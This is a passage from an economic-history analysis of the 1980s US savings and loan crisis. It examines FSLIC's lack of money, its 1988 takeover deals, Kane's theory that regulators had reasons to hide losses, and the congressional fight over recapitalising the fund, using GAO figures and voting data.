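These figures make the new managers look worse than they were. They often recorded loan losses that their predecessors had concealed or put off recognizing, and closing the thrifts would not have avoided those losses. GAO could not tell whether the thrifts would have done worse under their old managers. But after the quarter in which they entered, the 45 also lost $1.3 billion on their day-to-day operations, mainly because their interest costs exceeded their income. FSLIC would have avoided that loss by closing them on entry, which GAO concluded would have been cheaper.

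New managers could stop reckless lending and fraud, but a thrift with 76 cents of assets for every dollar of deposits still could not earn enough to pay the interest on those deposits. On this point, the program's results support the view that FSLIC needed money, because losses continued after the program removed the people who ran the worst thrifts.

### Paying with promises in 1988

FSLIC acted on 222 thrifts in 1988, far more than in any of the previous five years, but it still had little cash. According to Wolf's figures, only $5.4 billion of the $108 billion in assets involved belonged to thrifts it liquidated. It arranged takeovers of the rest and paid mainly with promises rather than cash.

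Many of these deals were part of the Southwest Plan, which the Bank Board announced in February 1988 to merge groups of insolvent Texas thrifts into stronger ones. *How to Take Savings and Loans Off the Sick List* (Gattuso and Buttarazzi, 1988) reported that the Bank Board expected the plan to cost $6 billion to $7 billion. It also warned that investors were wary of FSLIC's unsecured notes, and that buyers had to come from Texas, where some acquiring thrifts might themselves be insolvent under GAAP. By the end of the year, the estimate had risen to $25 billion in present value, or $44 billion in cash over the life of the agreements.

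Under the usual terms, as GAO describes them, FSLIC gave the buyer an interest-bearing note for the amount by which the thrift's debts exceeded the recorded value of its tangible assets. The worst loans and properties went into a pool of "covered assets". FSLIC guaranteed the pool a set rate of return until the buyer sold the assets, and promised to make up the difference if an asset sold for less than its guaranteed value, usually its original cost. The buyer also received tax benefits and often forbearance, a promise that the Bank Board would not enforce certain capital rules. Wolf asked why a thrift would still need forbearance if the deal had resolved its problems.

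**The Bluebonnet deal.** On December 22, 1988, Bluebonnet Savings Bank took over 15 insolvent thrifts with $1.8 billion of assets. The new owner put in $120 million. FSLIC forecast that it would pay the following over the life of the agreement:

| FSLIC's expected payments to Bluebonnet | $m |
|---|---|
| Ten-year note for the recorded shortfall | 837 |
| Interest on the note | 807 |
| Guaranteed returns and losses on covered assets | 1,709 |
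| Other | 25 |
| Total | 3,378 |

FSLIC put the present value of these payments at $1.85 billion. The difference between that and $3.4 billion is mostly interest. The government would also have paid interest if it had borrowed the money for FSLIC to pay in cash, so the difference does not show that the deal was expensive. The extra cost compared with government borrowing came from the rates FSLIC promised.

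Interest of $807 million on an $837 million note over ten years is about 9.6 percent a year. The contract set that rate 0.45 percentage points above the average cost of funds for Texas thrifts, so FSLIC must have expected that cost to be about 9.2 percent. The guaranteed return on covered assets started 2.35 points above the same cost and ended 1.73 points above it, falling from about 11.5 percent to 10.9 percent. That August, Pratt had assumed that money for the clean-up would cost 9 percent.

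The covered assets had a guaranteed value of $1,648 million. In the first year, FSLIC was paying about $42 million more on them, and $5 million more on the note, than if it had borrowed at 9 percent. If Bluebonnet sold the assets evenly over ten years, the excess would total about $250 million. Its present value would be about $180 million, or a tenth of what FSLIC said the deal would cost.

To avoid that excess, FSLIC would have needed $837 million to fill the shortfall and up to $1,648 million to buy the bad assets, or about $2.5 billion for one deal. At the end of 1987 it held $3.4 billion in investments.

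The guarantees also weakened the buyer's reason to sell covered assets. A $10 million covered loan might pay nothing and fetch $4 million today. If the buyer sells now, FSLIC owes it $6 million. If the buyer waits three years and gets the same price, FSLIC owes it the $6 million plus nearly $3.5 million of guaranteed return. Many contracts gave the buyer a share of unusually good sale prices to counter this. Some also allowed the government to buy an asset out of the pool and stop the payments, but it needed cash or another note to do so.

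Tax benefits added to the cost without appearing in FSLIC's accounts. FSLIC's payments to the buyer of a failed thrift were tax-free, and the buyer could use the thrift's losses to reduce its tax on other income. FSLIC estimated that the Treasury would lose $8.5 billion of revenue across all the 1988 and 1989 agreements and that buyers would pass back $4.3 billion of it through lower assistance payments, leaving a subsidy of $4.2 billion.

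Paying in promises therefore cost more than paying cash, as the FDIC also concludes, but it was not the main reason the 1988 deals were so expensive. A year earlier, FSLIC had projected that the 15 Bluebonnet thrifts would cost $612 million, a third of the final estimate. The projections were based on losses that the thrifts or FSLIC had already recorded, so they left out much of what the thrifts had lost on bad loans. Paying cash in 1988 would have saved perhaps a tenth on this deal, plus the tax subsidy. FSLIC could have saved much more by paying cash several years earlier, when many of the bad loans did not yet exist.

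Even generous promises did not attract enough buyers. FSLIC found no buyers for 18 insolvent thrifts, so it combined them into five, brought in new managers and expected to pay $13 billion to keep them going. FSLIC also still needed money despite the notes. GAO estimated in 1989 that FSLIC's work required another $85 billion, including $26 billion for cases that FSLIC had already acted on in 1988.

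### The money FSLIC did not spend

The argument from poverty is weakest for 1983 and 1984. The FDIC gives the estimated cost of each year's failures, though FSLIC often paid much of it later:

| Year | Thrifts that failed | Their assets, $bn | Estimated cost, $bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 11 | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| 1981 | 34 | 19.6 | 1.9 |
| 1982 | 73 | 22.2 | 1.5 |
| 1983 | 51 | 13.2 | 0.4 |
| 1984 | 26 | 5.6 | 0.9 |
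| 1985 | 54 | 22.6 | 7.4 |
| 1986 | 65 | 17.6 | 9.1 |
| 1987 | 59 | 15.0 | 5.7 |
| 1988 | 190 | 98.1 | 46.7 |

The failures of 1983 cost FSLIC $418 million, slightly less than it had collected in premiums the year before. It ended 1983 with $6.4 billion in reserves, a little more than it had started with. Over 1983 and 1984 it took on $1.3 billion of losses, about a fifth of its reserves, while the number of thrifts insolvent by tangible capital rose from 415 to 695.

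FSLIC could not have closed all 415 thrifts, but it might have been able to close the 222 that were insolvent under GAAP at the end of 1982. Those 222 had $63.5 billion of assets, according to Garcia's figures. At that year's loss rate of 6.8 percent, closing them would have cost $4.3 billion, which the fund could afford. At 15 percent, close to the 1984 rate, it would have cost $9.5 billion, more than the fund could afford.

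The true rate for the 222 is uncertain, and FSLIC would also have needed far more cash at the start than it had in reserves, unless it could find buyers who accepted notes. Still, it could have done considerably more than it did. It held back partly because the Bank Board relied on regulatory accounting, under which only 80 thrifts were insolvent at the end of 1982.

Officials had good reason not to empty the fund by closing the worst thrifts, because depositors at the others might then have doubted FSLIC's guarantee and started a run. Wolf still feared this in January 1989, when he urged Congress to act before FSLIC ran out of funds and caused a widespread loss of confidence.

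Later events suggest the danger was smaller than it may have seemed in 1983. In May 1987 GAO reported publicly that FSLIC had a deficit of $6.3 billion, and no general run followed. Depositors did demand higher rates from weak thrifts. According to the FDIC, even sound banks and thrifts in Texas had to pay about half a percentage point extra to keep their deposits. The premium on insolvent thrifts' deposits rose until Congress provided money in August 1989.

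By 1987 depositors may have been counting on Congress to pay, and Congress did authorize some borrowing that August. In 1983 an official could not have been sure that depositors would count on Congress. But even in 1980 FSLIC's reserves were little more than 1 percent of insured deposits, so depositors who relied on the guarantee must already have been relying partly on the government behind it. Fear of a run was a good reason to keep some of the $6.4 billion, but it does not explain why FSLIC used so little of it.

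FSLIC would have saved the most by first closing the insolvent thrifts that were losing money and leaving the profitable ones for later. According to the Heritage Foundation, 229 insolvent thrifts with $55 billion of assets were losing $2.7 billion a year at the end of 1985, while another 220 insolvent thrifts, of about the same total size, were making a profit.

FSLIC then had $4.6 billion of reserves. Failures in 1985 cost it about a third of the failed thrifts' assets. At that rate, it could have closed thrifts with $14 billion of assets, a quarter of the group that was losing money. This would have stopped losses of about $0.7 billion a year, or 15 cents a year for every dollar spent. At 1984's lower loss rate of about 15 percent, FSLIC could have closed more than half of the group with the same money and saved about 33 cents a year for every dollar spent. Some of the losses were write-offs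 of money already gone, so the true saving would have been smaller, but it would probably still have exceeded what FSLIC earned on its reserves, which it kept mostly in Treasury securities.

By this point, however, trying to close even the worst group would have emptied the fund and left most of the group open. The 45 thrifts in the Management Consignment Program show how quickly FSLIC lost the chance to close failed thrifts. They had $25 billion of assets when they entered the program, mostly in 1985 and early 1986. At the 1984 loss rate, closing them would have cost about $3.7 billion, almost exactly the primary reserve at the end of 1985. By December 1986 their recorded shortfall alone was $3.5 billion, and the primary reserve was down to about $1.9 billion. Lack of money does explain why FSLIC left these thrifts open in 1987, but the lack was partly the result of having waited while it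 still had money.

### Limits on growth and the shortage of examiners

Even if FSLIC could not close an insolvent thrift, the Bank Board could still stop the thrift from growing. Limiting growth costs almost nothing and caps what the insurer can lose, because a thrift can gamble only with the deposits it has.

Empire Savings and Loan of Mesquite, Texas, grew from about $13 million of assets in 1981 to more than $300 million in 1983. It funded this growth with large deposits, on which it paid about a percentage point more than commercial banks did. These deposits made up over 90 percent of its liabilities when it failed in March 1984. If Empire's growth had been limited to 25 percent a year, it would have had about $20 million of assets after two years. Even a total loss of those assets would have cost FSLIC only about $20 million, a small fraction of what it could lose on a $300 million thrift.

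The Bank Board imposed such limits after Empire's failure. A thrift that fell short of its capital standard could grow only by the interest it credited to existing deposits. Other thrifts needed a supervisor's permission to grow by more than 25 percent a year. In January 1985 the Bank Board also required thrifts to get its permission before putting more than 10 percent of their assets into direct investments, such as real estate and shares.

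The industry's asset growth slowed at once, from nearly 20 percent in 1984 to less than 10 percent in 1985. The total assets of thrifts insolvent by tangible capital had grown from $220 billion to $360 billion in two years, partly because more thrifts became insolvent. That total stopped rising after 1984.

These results suggest that earlier limits would have prevented a good deal of the damage. Between the end of 1982 and the end of 1985, thrifts' assets grew by 56 percent, more than twice the rate at banks, and much of the new money went into commercial property. The FDIC thinks that risky development loans were probably the main cause of thrift failures after 1982. The Bank Board could have restricted growth in 1983 without more money in the insurance fund, by writing the rule a year or two sooner.

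The growth limits could not repair thrifts that were already deeply insolvent. In the third quarter of 1986, well after the rules took effect, thrifts insolvent under GAAP were still running operating losses at an annual rate of about 2.6 percent of assets. A thrift that stops growing still owes interest on deposits with no assets behind them. The growth rule let weak thrifts add that interest to depositors' accounts, so they could keep delaying the point at which they ran out of cash. Growth limits could therefore have reduced the number of very expensive failures, but the insurer still needed money to close the thrifts that had already failed.

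The limits also depended on enforcement. Wolf's team at GAO studied 26 failed thrifts and found that 17 had more than doubled their liabilities in at least one year before they failed. About 88 percent had lent more to a single borrower than the rules allowed. One thrift promised examiners that it would stop lending to a particular borrower but kept lending until the loans reached $88 million. The strongest link between FSLIC's lack of money and the failure of cheaper controls is Wolf's view that the Bank Board had become a weaker regulator because it could no longer credibly threaten to liquidate a thrift.

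But the Bank Board made little use of the powers that did not depend on the fund. GAO's *Troubled Thrifts* (1989) examined 424 thrifts that the Board had selected for closer oversight and found that the Board had taken no formal enforcement action against more than half. Through 1984 the Board generally had only about five enforcement lawyers, so it pursued its strongest cases and compromised on many others.

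The Bank Board was also short of examiners. Its examiners earned an average of $24,775 in 1984, compared with $32,505 at the FDIC and $37,900 at the Federal Reserve, and thrifts regularly hired away the experienced ones. When the Bank Board moved its southwestern district office from Little Rock to Dallas in September 1983, the number of examinations in the district fell by a third and stayed low through 1984 and 1985. Meanwhile, Texas thrifts more than doubled their assets between 1982 and 1985.

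Thrifts paid for their own supervision, so the fund's reserves did not determine how many examiners the Bank Board could hire. The White House budget office and the federal personnel agency set the limits on staff and pay. In 1985 the Bank Board got around those limits by transferring its examiners to the Federal Home Loan Banks, and the examination and supervisory staff grew from 1,063 that June to 2,068 three years later. At the FDIC's 1984 salary, a thousand extra examiners would have cost about $33 million a year, less than a tenth of what FSLIC collected in premiums in 1982.

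## The view that officials and Congress chose to leave the fund short

FSLIC could not raise enough money by itself, but the government could have supplied it at any time. Congress authorized none until August 1987, and then far less than the failed thrifts would cost. On the rival view, the people who could have filled the fund, or asked others to fill it, chose to leave it short. Some supporters of this view blame the regulators, and others blame Congress and the White House.

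### Why an official might hide a loss

The economist Edward Kane's *How Incentive-Incompatible Deposit-Insurance Funds Fail* (1989) treats an insurance official as an agent of taxpayers, who cannot easily watch what the official does. Officials want to appear in control of what they supervise, and many also hope to move to a better job, which requires a clean reputation. Closing a failed thrift puts a loss on the public record under their names, while leaving it open lets them put off recording the loss, perhaps until a successor has to report it.

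Suppose the official responsible for the invented thrift expects to leave in two years and thinks there is a one-in-four chance that its losses will become public before then. Closing the thrift now would cost taxpayers $21 million, and waiting two years would raise the cost to $29 million. But the loss the official can expect to answer for would fall from $21 million to about $7 million (a quarter of $29 million), so the official benefits from waiting.

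The argument depends on taxpayers noticing recorded losses more than hidden ones. Kane (1987) says in *No Room for Weak Links in the Chain of Deposit Insurance Reform* that both taxpayers and politicians do. FSLIC recorded a loss only when it acted on a thrift, so its managers had considerable influence over when anyone would notice.

Kane's most detailed evidence comes from Ohio, where a separate, state-approved fund insured some thrifts. In 1980 state examiners found that Home State Savings Bank, the fund's largest member, was lending too heavily to a securities firm called E.S.M. The losses were still small, and the examiners recommended strong and immediate action. Successive heads of the state agency let the bank carry on and approved new branches for it, while the fund approved every dividend the bank asked to pay. By the time the bank failed in March 1985, it had lost $145 million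 on E.S.M., and its losses exceeded everything the fund held.

Lack of money cannot explain the decision in 1980, when stopping the loans would have cost the fund little. The records that Kane cites show that the officials knew about the problem, but not why they left it alone. They may have feared for their careers, but they may also have trusted the bank's managers, who signed a series of agreements to behave better and broke them.

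Thomson distinguishes Kane's explanation from FSLIC's lack of money. In Kane's explanation, forbearance may have been a good bet for officials and their political backers even if it was a bad one for taxpayers. But FSLIC also lacked the money to deal with the losses. Thomson argues that regulators could not have moved against large numbers of insolvent thrifts, even if doing so had been in their interest, because the President would not ask for funds and Congress would not provide them.

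If both points are right, FSLIC's lack of money and the regulators' reluctance to close thrifts were each enough to keep most of the failed ones open. FSLIC might not have spent more even if it had the money, which fits its record in 1983 and 1984, when it used little of its reserves. Thomson also attributes the lack of money to decisions by the President and Congress.

### Why closing a thrift counted as spending

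The Reagan administration, which took office in January 1981, wanted to reduce the government's role in the economy and hold down non-defence spending. Romer and Weingast (1991) argue in *Political Foundations of the Thrift Debacle* that the administration therefore preferred not to acknowledge a thrift problem that would need public money. Asking Congress for money would also have meant bargaining with opponents who wanted funds for their own programs.

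Robert Litan, an economist at the Brookings Institution, adds a reason specific to the early 1980s in a comment published with Romer and Weingast's paper. Dealing with thrifts' market-value losses would have meant liquidating most thrifts or paying others to take them over. Few people then believed anyone else could replace thrifts as home lenders, so officials and Congress bet on a fall in interest rates instead.

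Some of the administration's own economists disagreed with its policy. In 1984 the President's Council of Economic Advisers called for reform of deposit insurance because it encouraged risk-taking. In February 1986 the council explained how insolvent thrifts gambled for recovery and warned that taxpayers might have to pay for FSLIC. The administration did not act on either warning.

Federal budget rules strengthened the case for waiting, because they counted money when it was spent rather than when the loss occurred. If FSLIC closes the invented thrift and pays its depositors directly, the $104 million payout is added to that year's federal deficit. Selling the thrift's assets brings back $83 million, but mostly in later years. If FSLIC leaves the thrift open, the thrift's $87,000 premium slightly reduces that year's deficit, and the $4 million the thrift loses that year does not appear in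 the budget.

The government had good reason to regard the hidden loss as its own. In March 1982 Congress passed a resolution placing the "full faith and credit" of the United States behind the deposit insurers. The resolution gave them no way to draw on the Treasury, and it lapsed when that Congress ended. An industry foundation nevertheless cited it in national advertisements in 1985 to reassure depositors at FSLIC-insured thrifts. Kane points out that no member of Congress publicly denied the claim.

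Borrowing from somewhere other than the Treasury could still add to the deficit. GAO reports that FSLIC had arranged loans of $200 million and $700 million through the Federal Home Loan Banks, and that the White House budget office counted one of them as spending. In December 1985 Congress made the deficit figure even more important by passing the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings law, which set yearly deficit limits and required automatic spending cuts if the government was going to exceed them.

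### Gray's request and the Financing Corporation

In July 1985 the Bank Board's economists estimated that dealing with the thrifts insolvent at the end of 1984 would cost more than $15 billion in present value. FSLIC then had $5.5 billion of assets. Edwin Gray, the Bank Board's chairman, told the Senate Banking Committee that this was a worst case and very unlikely. The committee's chairman, Jake Garn, and its senior Democrat, William Proxmire, agreed.

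That October, Gray announced that FSLIC needed about $15 billion of new capital. He told Congress that if the Bank Board dealt with all its cases immediately, the fund would run out of money within a year.

A regulator who only wanted to hide losses would not have made this announcement. Romer and Weingast explain it by the same concern about blame that Kane describes. By the autumn, people at the Bank Board knew that FSLIC was going broke, and they could expect to take the blame if they said nothing. This is plausible, but it makes Kane's theory harder to test, because concern about blame can explain both silence and disclosure. The theory is more useful if it predicts when officials will switch from one to the other. Here, they switched when they no longer expected the losses to stay hidden until they had left office.

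In mid-1986 the Treasury and the Bank Board presented a plan to raise the money through a new body, the Financing Corporation. The twelve Federal Home Loan Banks would give the corporation up to $3 billion from their accumulated profits. Over five years, it would sell investors $15 billion of 20- to 30-year bonds and pass the proceeds to FSLIC.

To guarantee repayment of the principal, the Corporation would use up to $2.2 billion of the Banks' money to buy zero-coupon bonds, which pay nothing until they mature. At an interest rate of 8 percent, a bond bought for $10 pays about $100 after 30 years, so the Corporation needed to set aside only about $10 for every $100 it borrowed.

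It would still owe interest in the meantime, which thrifts would pay through their insurance premiums. At the 7.8 percent that GAO assumed, interest on $15 billion comes to about $1.2 billion a year. By the end of the five years, the interest would take up nearly all of thrifts' regular premiums, and it would continue to do so for some years afterwards. FSLIC would have had little left to handle later failures.

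Treasury officials told GAO that two requirements had largely determined the design: the industry had to pay, and the federal deficit must not rise. In the first version of the bill, FSLIC would have paid the interest out of its premiums. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) pointed out that these payments would count as federal spending. The drafters then changed the bill so that thrifts would pay part of their premiums directly to the Corporation, which was outside the budget. In a memorandum quoted by the Heritage Foundation, CBO called the plan a "budgetary gimmick".

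GAO pointed to a simpler and cheaper method, in which FSLIC would borrow the $15 billion from the Treasury and repay it with the same money from the Banks and the thrifts. GAO assumed that investors would charge the Corporation half a percentage point more than they charged the Treasury. On $15 billion that is $75 million a year, with a present value of about $900 million over 30 years. The Heritage Foundation put the extra cost at more than $1 billion. But the Treasury loan would have added $15 billion to the deficit as FSLIC spent it, and the administration was willing to have thrifts pay roughly $1 billion more to avoid that.

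The Treasury and the Bank Board said the plan would give FSLIC $25 billion over five years, including $10 billion from FSLIC's own income. In GAO's simulation, the plan reached $25 billion if thrifts kept paying the special premium for at least six years, or if FSLIC earned as much from selling failed thrifts' assets as the Bank Board forecast. If neither happened, it usually fell short by less than $1 billion.

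### The fight in Congress

The plan had little open opposition in 1986, but several members of Congress tried to use it for other purposes. Garn at first wanted it to include broader banking deregulation. Proxmire threatened to hold up the Senate bill unless it dealt with "nonbank banks", the banking businesses of companies such as Sears. The House committee under Fernand St Germain added housing programs to the plan.

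Jim Wright of Texas, then the House majority leader, removed the bill from the House calendar before a vote. Texas bankers and developers had complained to him that regulators were restricting property loans and refusing to renegotiate bad ones. Wright let the bill return after Gray promised that regulators would cooperate with struggling Texas thrifts. Senator David Pryor of Arkansas also told regulators, in a letter of October 3, 1986, that he was holding up the Senate bill until they corrected "abuses" in their treatment of thrifts (quoted in Adams 1990, *The S&L Debacle*).

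In October 1986 the House passed its bill, which allowed $15 billion of borrowing over three years. The Senate's version allowed $3 billion and left out the housing programs. The session ended before the two chambers could agree, and both bills lapsed. Wright's hold had been brief, but it used up some of the few weeks left in the session. Regulators also learned from it that they would have to go easier on thrifts in exchange for money.

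In 1987 the argument turned to how much money FSLIC should get. The US League of Savings Institutions, the industry's main trade association, lobbied for $5 billion over two years and for rules requiring forbearance in economically depressed areas. On March 31 a House subcommittee voted 23 to 20 for $15 billion over five years. The next day the full committee voted 25 to 24 for $5 billion over two years instead.

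Ryan, who covered the dispute for the *Texas Observer*, reported that Wright, by then the Speaker, had argued against the $15 billion in a closed meeting of committee members. Wright changed his mind at the end of April. A colleague told Ryan that Wright had received better information about FSLIC's condition. A congressional staff member thought that newspaper articles portraying Wright as the thrifts' errand boy had also influenced him.

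St Germain then proposed an amendment to restore the $15 billion, which lost by 153 votes to 258 on May 5. The House passed the $5 billion bill by 402 to 6. The Senate had approved $7.5 billion over two years. After the administration threatened a veto, the two chambers' lead negotiators agreed on $10.8 billion, of which no more than $3.75 billion could be borrowed in any one year. President Reagan signed the Competitive Equality Banking Act on August 10, 1987.

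| Date | New borrowing | Estimated need at the time |
|---|---|---|
| October 1985 | About $15bn (Gray's request) | More than $15bn (Bank Board economists, July) |
| October 1986 | $15bn (House), $3bn (Senate) | $16bn for insolvent thrifts, $29bn including nearly insolvent ones (Heritage Foundation, August) |
| Early 1987 | $15bn over five years (Treasury and Bank Board) | $23.5bn (Bank Board) |
| Spring 1987 | $5bn (House), $7.5bn (Senate), each over two years | $23.5bn (Bank Board) |
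| August 1987 | $10.8bn, at most $3.75bn a year (the act) | Up to $50bn (GAO, cited by Romer and Weingast) |

FSLIC could also spend its own income, so the gaps were somewhat smaller than the table suggests. But new borrowing fell from about all of the estimated need in 1985 to less than a quarter of it in 1987.

The $5 billion and $15 billion plans also differed less at first than their totals suggest. The administration's plan spread its borrowing over five years, at $3 billion a year. The League's version came to $2.5 billion a year, only $1 billion less for FSLIC over the first two years. The main difference was that FSLIC would have to return to Congress in 1989 under the League's plan. Representative Steve Bartlett of Texas told Ryan that even the thrifts' allies admitted $5 billion would not last long.

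None of these yearly amounts would have reduced the backlog quickly. Closing the 445 thrifts that were insolvent under GAAP in September 1986 would have cost $28.2 billion, assuming a cost of 25 percent of their assets. If FSLIC had borrowed the full $3.75 billion allowed by the act and added the $1.6 billion of premiums left after interest on the new bonds, it could have closed thrifts with $21.4 billion of assets. If the other thrifts had lost 5 percent of their assets over the year, closing them would then have cost about $27.4 billion, which is $0.8 billion less than the cost of the backlog before FSLIC spent $5.35 billion.

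### Why Congress preferred delay

Romer and Weingast think that Congress was the main source of forbearance between 1985 and 1987, and that it was behaving normally. Members want to win re-election, so they respond to the groups that watch what they do and can reward or punish them for it. A few members, especially committee chairmen, can block a bill on their own, and the groups they listen to have the most influence.

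Almost no organized group wanted to give FSLIC enough money. Insolvent thrifts wanted to stay open. Healthy thrifts wanted FSLIC to survive, since its collapse would frighten their depositors, but they expected to pay for whatever it borrowed. Depositors wanted the guarantee honoured and had little reason to care how. Taxpayers would have gained most from early action, but few knew about the problem. A politician who spent $15 billion to save $50 billion later also could not easily prove that the $50 billion had ever been at risk.

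Members of Congress also had reasons to doubt the warnings. Agencies often claim that disaster will follow unless they get more money. Falling interest rates had appeared to rescue the industry in 1983, and the thrifts' official accounts still made the problem look small.

Romer and Weingast test part of this account with the vote on St Germain's amendment. They estimate how the probability of a vote for the $15 billion varied with the number of healthy and insolvent thrifts in a member's state, divided by its number of congressional districts. The estimate allows for party, general voting record, membership of the banking committee and donations from the thrift industry's two largest political funds. For members outside the committee with a voting record typical of their party, it gives these probabilities:

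| Healthy thrifts per district | Democrat votes for $15bn | Republican votes for $15bn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 51% |
| 5 (the average) | 31% | 39% |
| 10 | 19% | 27% |

Members from states with many healthy thrifts were much less likely to support the larger sum. Donations had no clear effect, although the figures leave out speaking fees and some other payments. The result is good evidence that opposition came from more than a few legislators with friends at failing thrifts. But it comes from only one vote, and Romer and Weingast had no data for individual districts. States with many healthy thrifts per district may also have differed in other ways that affected how their members voted.

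Romer and Weingast's second piece of evidence is how little anyone fought over the issue. Even a small group of members can force a recorded vote to show where they stand. Apart from votes on final passage, the House and Senate each held only two recorded votes on the bill in 1987. Romer and Weingast conclude that members did not think voters were paying attention.

Litan accepts most of this account but gives an example that does not fit. In the 1970s both the thrift industry and the Bank Board asked Congress to allow adjustable-rate mortgages, which would have greatly reduced the losses of the early 1980s. Congress refused because consumer groups objected. The example fits the broader theory better than it fits a simple story of industry control, because another organized group was paying attention.

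The theory also implies that a bigger shortfall could be easier to fund. Romer and Weingast estimate that the industry could have covered roughly $15 billion to $20 billion over five years. Healthy thrifts had reason to oppose spending within that range because they would pay for it. Taxpayers would pay for anything more, and healthy thrifts would benefit from a sounder guarantee at little further cost. This may help explain why Congress provided $50 billion in 1989 after refusing $15 billion in 1987. Litan doubts this explanation and gives more credit to journalists, who had by then accepted the economists' warnings, and to embarrassment over the Bank Board's expensive deals of 1988.

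### Whether thrifts wanted an insurer too poor to close them

FSLIC could not close many thrifts without money, so weak thrifts had an interest in keeping it short of money. Adams claims that supporters of the $5 billion limit said in the House debate that they wanted to stop FSLIC from closing thrifts. Such a statement would settle whether they left the fund short on purpose, but Adams quotes no speech. The claim comes from a polemical talk given three years after the debate, which also dates FSLIC's $6.3 billion deficit to 1985 instead of 1986.

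Romer and Weingast cite press reports from the time that support a milder version of this view. Supporters of the House bill said they wanted to keep regulators "on a short leash". Gray complained that some of the worst-managed thrifts had pushed for the bill's forbearance rules to "hamstring" regulators. Stephen Neal, who led the opposition to St Germain's amendment, described the choice as one between more money with less oversight and less money with more oversight.

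Healthy thrifts had a simpler reason to resist, which was that the more FSLIC borrowed, the more likely they were to go on paying the special premium. Under the administration's plan, the premium was due to disappear between 1988 and 1992 unless FSLIC still needed it badly. It cost a thrift with $100 million of deposits $125,000 a year. In 1986 the median thrift earned about 0.8 percent of its assets after tax, or roughly $840,000 for a thrift with $105 million of assets, so the premium was equal to about 15 percent of that profit.

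The vote on St Germain's amendment allows a rough comparison of the two motives. Members from states with many insolvent thrifts were, if anything, more likely to support the $15 billion, though they should have been the most hostile to it if fear of closure had driven the opposition. A typical Democrat's estimated probability of voting for it was 26 percent with no insolvent thrifts per district and 40 percent with three, but this estimate is much less certain than the one for healthy thrifts. Romer and Weingast also point out that depositors worried about failing thrifts may have pushed members to support the money. Even so, the vote supports the explanation based on premiums better than the one based on fear of closure.

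A wish to save money does not explain the forbearance rules in the 1987 act, because they did nothing to lower a healthy thrift's premiums. The rules let a thrift in a depressed area stay open with capital of only 0.5 percent of its assets, instead of the usual 3 percent. Thrifts in farming and oil states could also keep using the lenient accounting rules of 1982. These provisions helped thrifts that regulators might otherwise have closed. The League represented both healthy and weak thrifts, and its proposal kept the sum small, as the healthy ones wanted, and included the forbearance that the weak ones wanted.

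Some supporters of the League's plan also had a respectable reason for giving FSLIC money in small amounts. They thought the Bank Board needed the discipline of returning to Congress after two years to explain what it had done. GAO agreed that the administration's plan provided too little oversight. But it saw no reason Congress could not supervise a five-year plan equally well, and it warned that a second request for money could cause another costly delay.

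### What the fund could not do and the government would not do

The Bank Board's defenders can reply that no agency can spend what Congress withholds. This is a good answer for the period after October 1985, because Gray had asked for money by then and Congress took 22 months to provide less than he requested. During those months the opportunity cost of leaving failed thrifts open was generally rising, according to the estimates for 1985 to 1989 in Kane and Yu's *How Much Did Capital Forbearance Add to the Cost of the S&L Insurance Mess* (1994).

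The reply is much weaker for the years before 1985. The Bank Board had not asked Congress for a large sum, so Congress had not refused one. Romer and Weingast find little sign that the Board disagreed with forbearance in those years. The Board had also written many of the accounting rules that later led members of Congress to doubt its warnings.

Richard Breeden (1990), then chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, criticized this concealment in particular in *Issues Involving Financial Institutions and Accounting Principles*. He told the Senate that whether to leave troubled thrifts open was a separate question from whether to make them look solvent. He said that if regulators expected the thrifts to recover, they should have said so openly and let Congress judge the bet for itself. In December 1983, a group of federal financial regulators led by Vice President Bush recommended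 that the Bank Board adopt the FDIC's accounting and capital standards. Legislation to require this did not reach Congress until early 1987 and became law in August 1989.

The government behind FSLIC had no comparable shortage of money. The Treasury could borrow for 30 years at about 7.3 percent when GAO studied the plan, and lending FSLIC $15 billion would have required only a vote. The administration and Congress did not do so because they wanted to keep the deficit down and make the industry pay. Although FSLIC can fairly be described as unable to close failed thrifts after 1985, the administration and Congress were unwilling throughout to provide the money.

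Some of that unwillingness was an honest mistake. In 1983 a member of Congress who looked at thrifts' reported accounts and falling interest rates could reasonably have believed that the danger had passed. The Bank Board's $23.5 billion estimate and GAO's warning in March had made this much harder to believe by May 1987, when the House voted for only $5 billion.

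## What waiting cost, and the view that it was a fair bet

If the danger really had been passing in 1983, leaving failed thrifts open could have been the cheapest policy even for an insurer with plenty of money. On this view, waiting was a bet that many thrifts would recover at no cost to FSLIC.

The bet made sense in 1982 because most of the losses came from interest rates. When new mortgages paid 11 percent, the invented thrift owed $21 million more than its assets would sell for. If that rate fell to 9 percent, its old mortgages would sell for about $94 million instead of $80 million, and the shortfall would shrink to about $7 million without anyone putting in money. Rates did fall sharply after 1982. In 1987, GAO called the early decision to wait "not unreasonable".

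The losses at the peak may also have been smaller than they looked, according to *The Failure and Survival of Thrifts* (Benston, Carhill and Olasov, 1991). A borrower who took a mortgage at 15 percent in 1981 could refinance once rates dropped, and part of the 15 percent paid the lender for that right. Discounting the payments on an old 8 percent loan at the full 15 percent therefore exaggerates the loss.

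But Thomson points out that the same right to refinance made the bet lopsided. When rates rise, a thrift is stuck with its old mortgages, but when they fall, its borrowers can refinance, which typically saves them money once rates are about two percentage points below the old rate. Thrifts could therefore lose the high-rate loans they had made in 1981 just as those loans became valuable. This mattered less for the 8 percent mortgages, because thrifts only needed those to regain their face value.

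### The return an insolvent thrift needs

Even with lower rates, an insolvent thrift still had to meet Garcia's condition for a profit, r/c > L/A. A thrift with $110 million of liabilities, $100 million of assets and a funding cost of 8 percent must earn more than 8.8 percent on its assets (1.1 times 8 percent) before it pays any staff.

Running costs of $1 million raise the return the thrift needs to break even to 9.8 percent. If it earns the usual 1.5 percentage points more than the interest rate it pays, its return is 9.5 percent and it loses $300,000 a year. A competitor with the same assets, running costs and return but only $95 million of liabilities makes a profit of $900,000. If the insolvent thrift somehow earned 10.5 percent every year and used all its profits to pay down debt, it would still need about ten years to become solvent.

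GAO's figures for thrifts that were insolvent in December 1982 and still open in September 1986 fit this arithmetic:

| GAAP net worth in September 1986, percent of assets | Thrifts | Profitable in 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Below −10 | 17 | 1 |
| −10 to −3 | 34 | 18 |
| −3 to 0 | 29 | 27 |
| 0 to 3 | 35 | 29 |
| Above 3 | 30 | 25 |

Thrifts that were only slightly insolvent usually made money, while those far below zero almost never did. (Heavy losses also push net worth down, so the table shows more than the effect of the condition.)

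### Gambling for recovery

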